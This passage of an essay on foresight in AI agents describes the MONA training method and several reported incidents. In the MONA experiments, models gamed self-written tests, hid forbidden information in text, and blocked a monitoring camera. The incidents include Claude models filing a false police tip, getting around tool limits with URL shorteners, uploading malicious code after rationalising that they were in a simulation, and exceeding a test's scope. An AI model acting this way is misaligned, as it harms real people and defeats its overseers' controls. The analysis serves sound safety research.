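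Language-model agents are therefore poor examples for either claim. They can't show that competence arises with no prediction in its history, because their training is full of human foresight. Since many of them write predictions down, they also can't easily show that a system acts without predicting. A fast agent that answers without written reasoning is a better candidate for the run-time claim, but the rhyming experiment shows that even such an agent may be looking ahead internally.

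### Limiting which consequences training can teach

If an agent's far-sighted behaviour comes from training, developers should be able to change it by changing the time horizon used in training. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with a method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action at step t by the rewards that follow it,

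r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An action can therefore gain credit for setting up a reward much later, even if nobody understands how it did so. MONA judges the action by

r(t) + A(t),

where A(t) is an overseer's opinion, given without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes. The agent gets no credit for later rewards that its action happens to bring about.

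Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and its final reward depends on passing its own tests. Say it passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. If the discount factor γ is 1, ordinary training credits thorough tests with 0.60 and trivial tests with 0.95, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, if an overseer scores the thorough tests at 0.8 and the trivial ones at 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests instead. The later pass rate affects only how the model learns to write programs.

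Farquhar and colleagues used a task of this kind in one of three experiments. With ordinary training, a language model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, which led to fewer correct programs. In another experiment, a language model handled loan applications in two steps, and the reward favoured decisions that depended on information the first step was supposed to leave out. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide that information in the wording of the first step. In the last experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in a simulated room. A camera was meant to stop it after one box, but the agent learned to block the camera's view with a box so that it could push in more than one.

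MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three cases, without the overseer having to recognise it or receiving information that ordinary training lacked. This is fairly direct evidence that controlling training-time foresight can change what a finished policy does. It also supports the practical hope behind the objection, that developers can make some dangers less likely by choosing what a policy learns about the future in training.

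The experiments were small, though. Two had only two steps, and the third took place on a grid. MONA stops training from rewarding long schemes, but it doesn't remove the ability to form them. The language models had already learned from human text, and a model could still write out a long plan within one step. An agent versatile enough to meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem would contain a predictive model however its developers had trained it.

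MONA also limits the agent's ability, because the overseer's foresight replaces trial and error as the guide to distant consequences. The agent therefore has little reason to adopt a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. An AlphaZero trained on the approval of club players would probably have missed much of what made it strong. If overseers begin to base their approval on how similar actions turned out, distant consequences influence training again through their judgements.

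### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which its Claude models took actions they shouldn't have on real computers and websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened on 18 July, while the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

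According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

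The tip reads as though its writer expected a detective to follow it up. Real witnesses do expect that, and language models learn from how they write. The model could therefore have imitated writing shaped by other people's foresight without using any of its own at that moment. It might equally have considered that the police would read the tip, or assumed that nobody would because this was an exercise. The task, the instructions and the tip are consistent with all of these explanations. Telling them apart would require the model's reasoning from that run or an examination of its activations. Anthropic says it gave less detail about each case than it normally would, partly to protect the organisations involved.

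LeCun's warning that agents are hazardous without foresight fits this case rather well. The case can be explained without assuming that the model was scheming, and a model that had properly considered the effect on a murder inquiry should have stopped. His remark that agents do what people ask fits only in part, because nobody had asked for false evidence, even though nobody had told the model not to use forms.

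According to Fortune, most of the behaviour in the report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In some cases it used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. An agent might think of this by predicting what the tool would accept. It might also have learned that trying another route tends to work, after training on many sandbox tasks that rewarded only success.

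An earlier incident left better evidence of what a model was considering. During a security test, a Claude model uploaded malicious code to a public library of software packages, and 15 real systems ran it. The Decoder reports that the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it took the date, 2026, as evidence of that. Anthropic's wider investigation of such incidents similarly found that Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

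Leaky sandboxes don't explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

The model that uploaded the package had judged the act correctly for the real world, but then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. Given that false belief, a world model of the kind LeCun recommends would have predicted no real victims, and a guardrail that checked the prediction would have allowed the upload.
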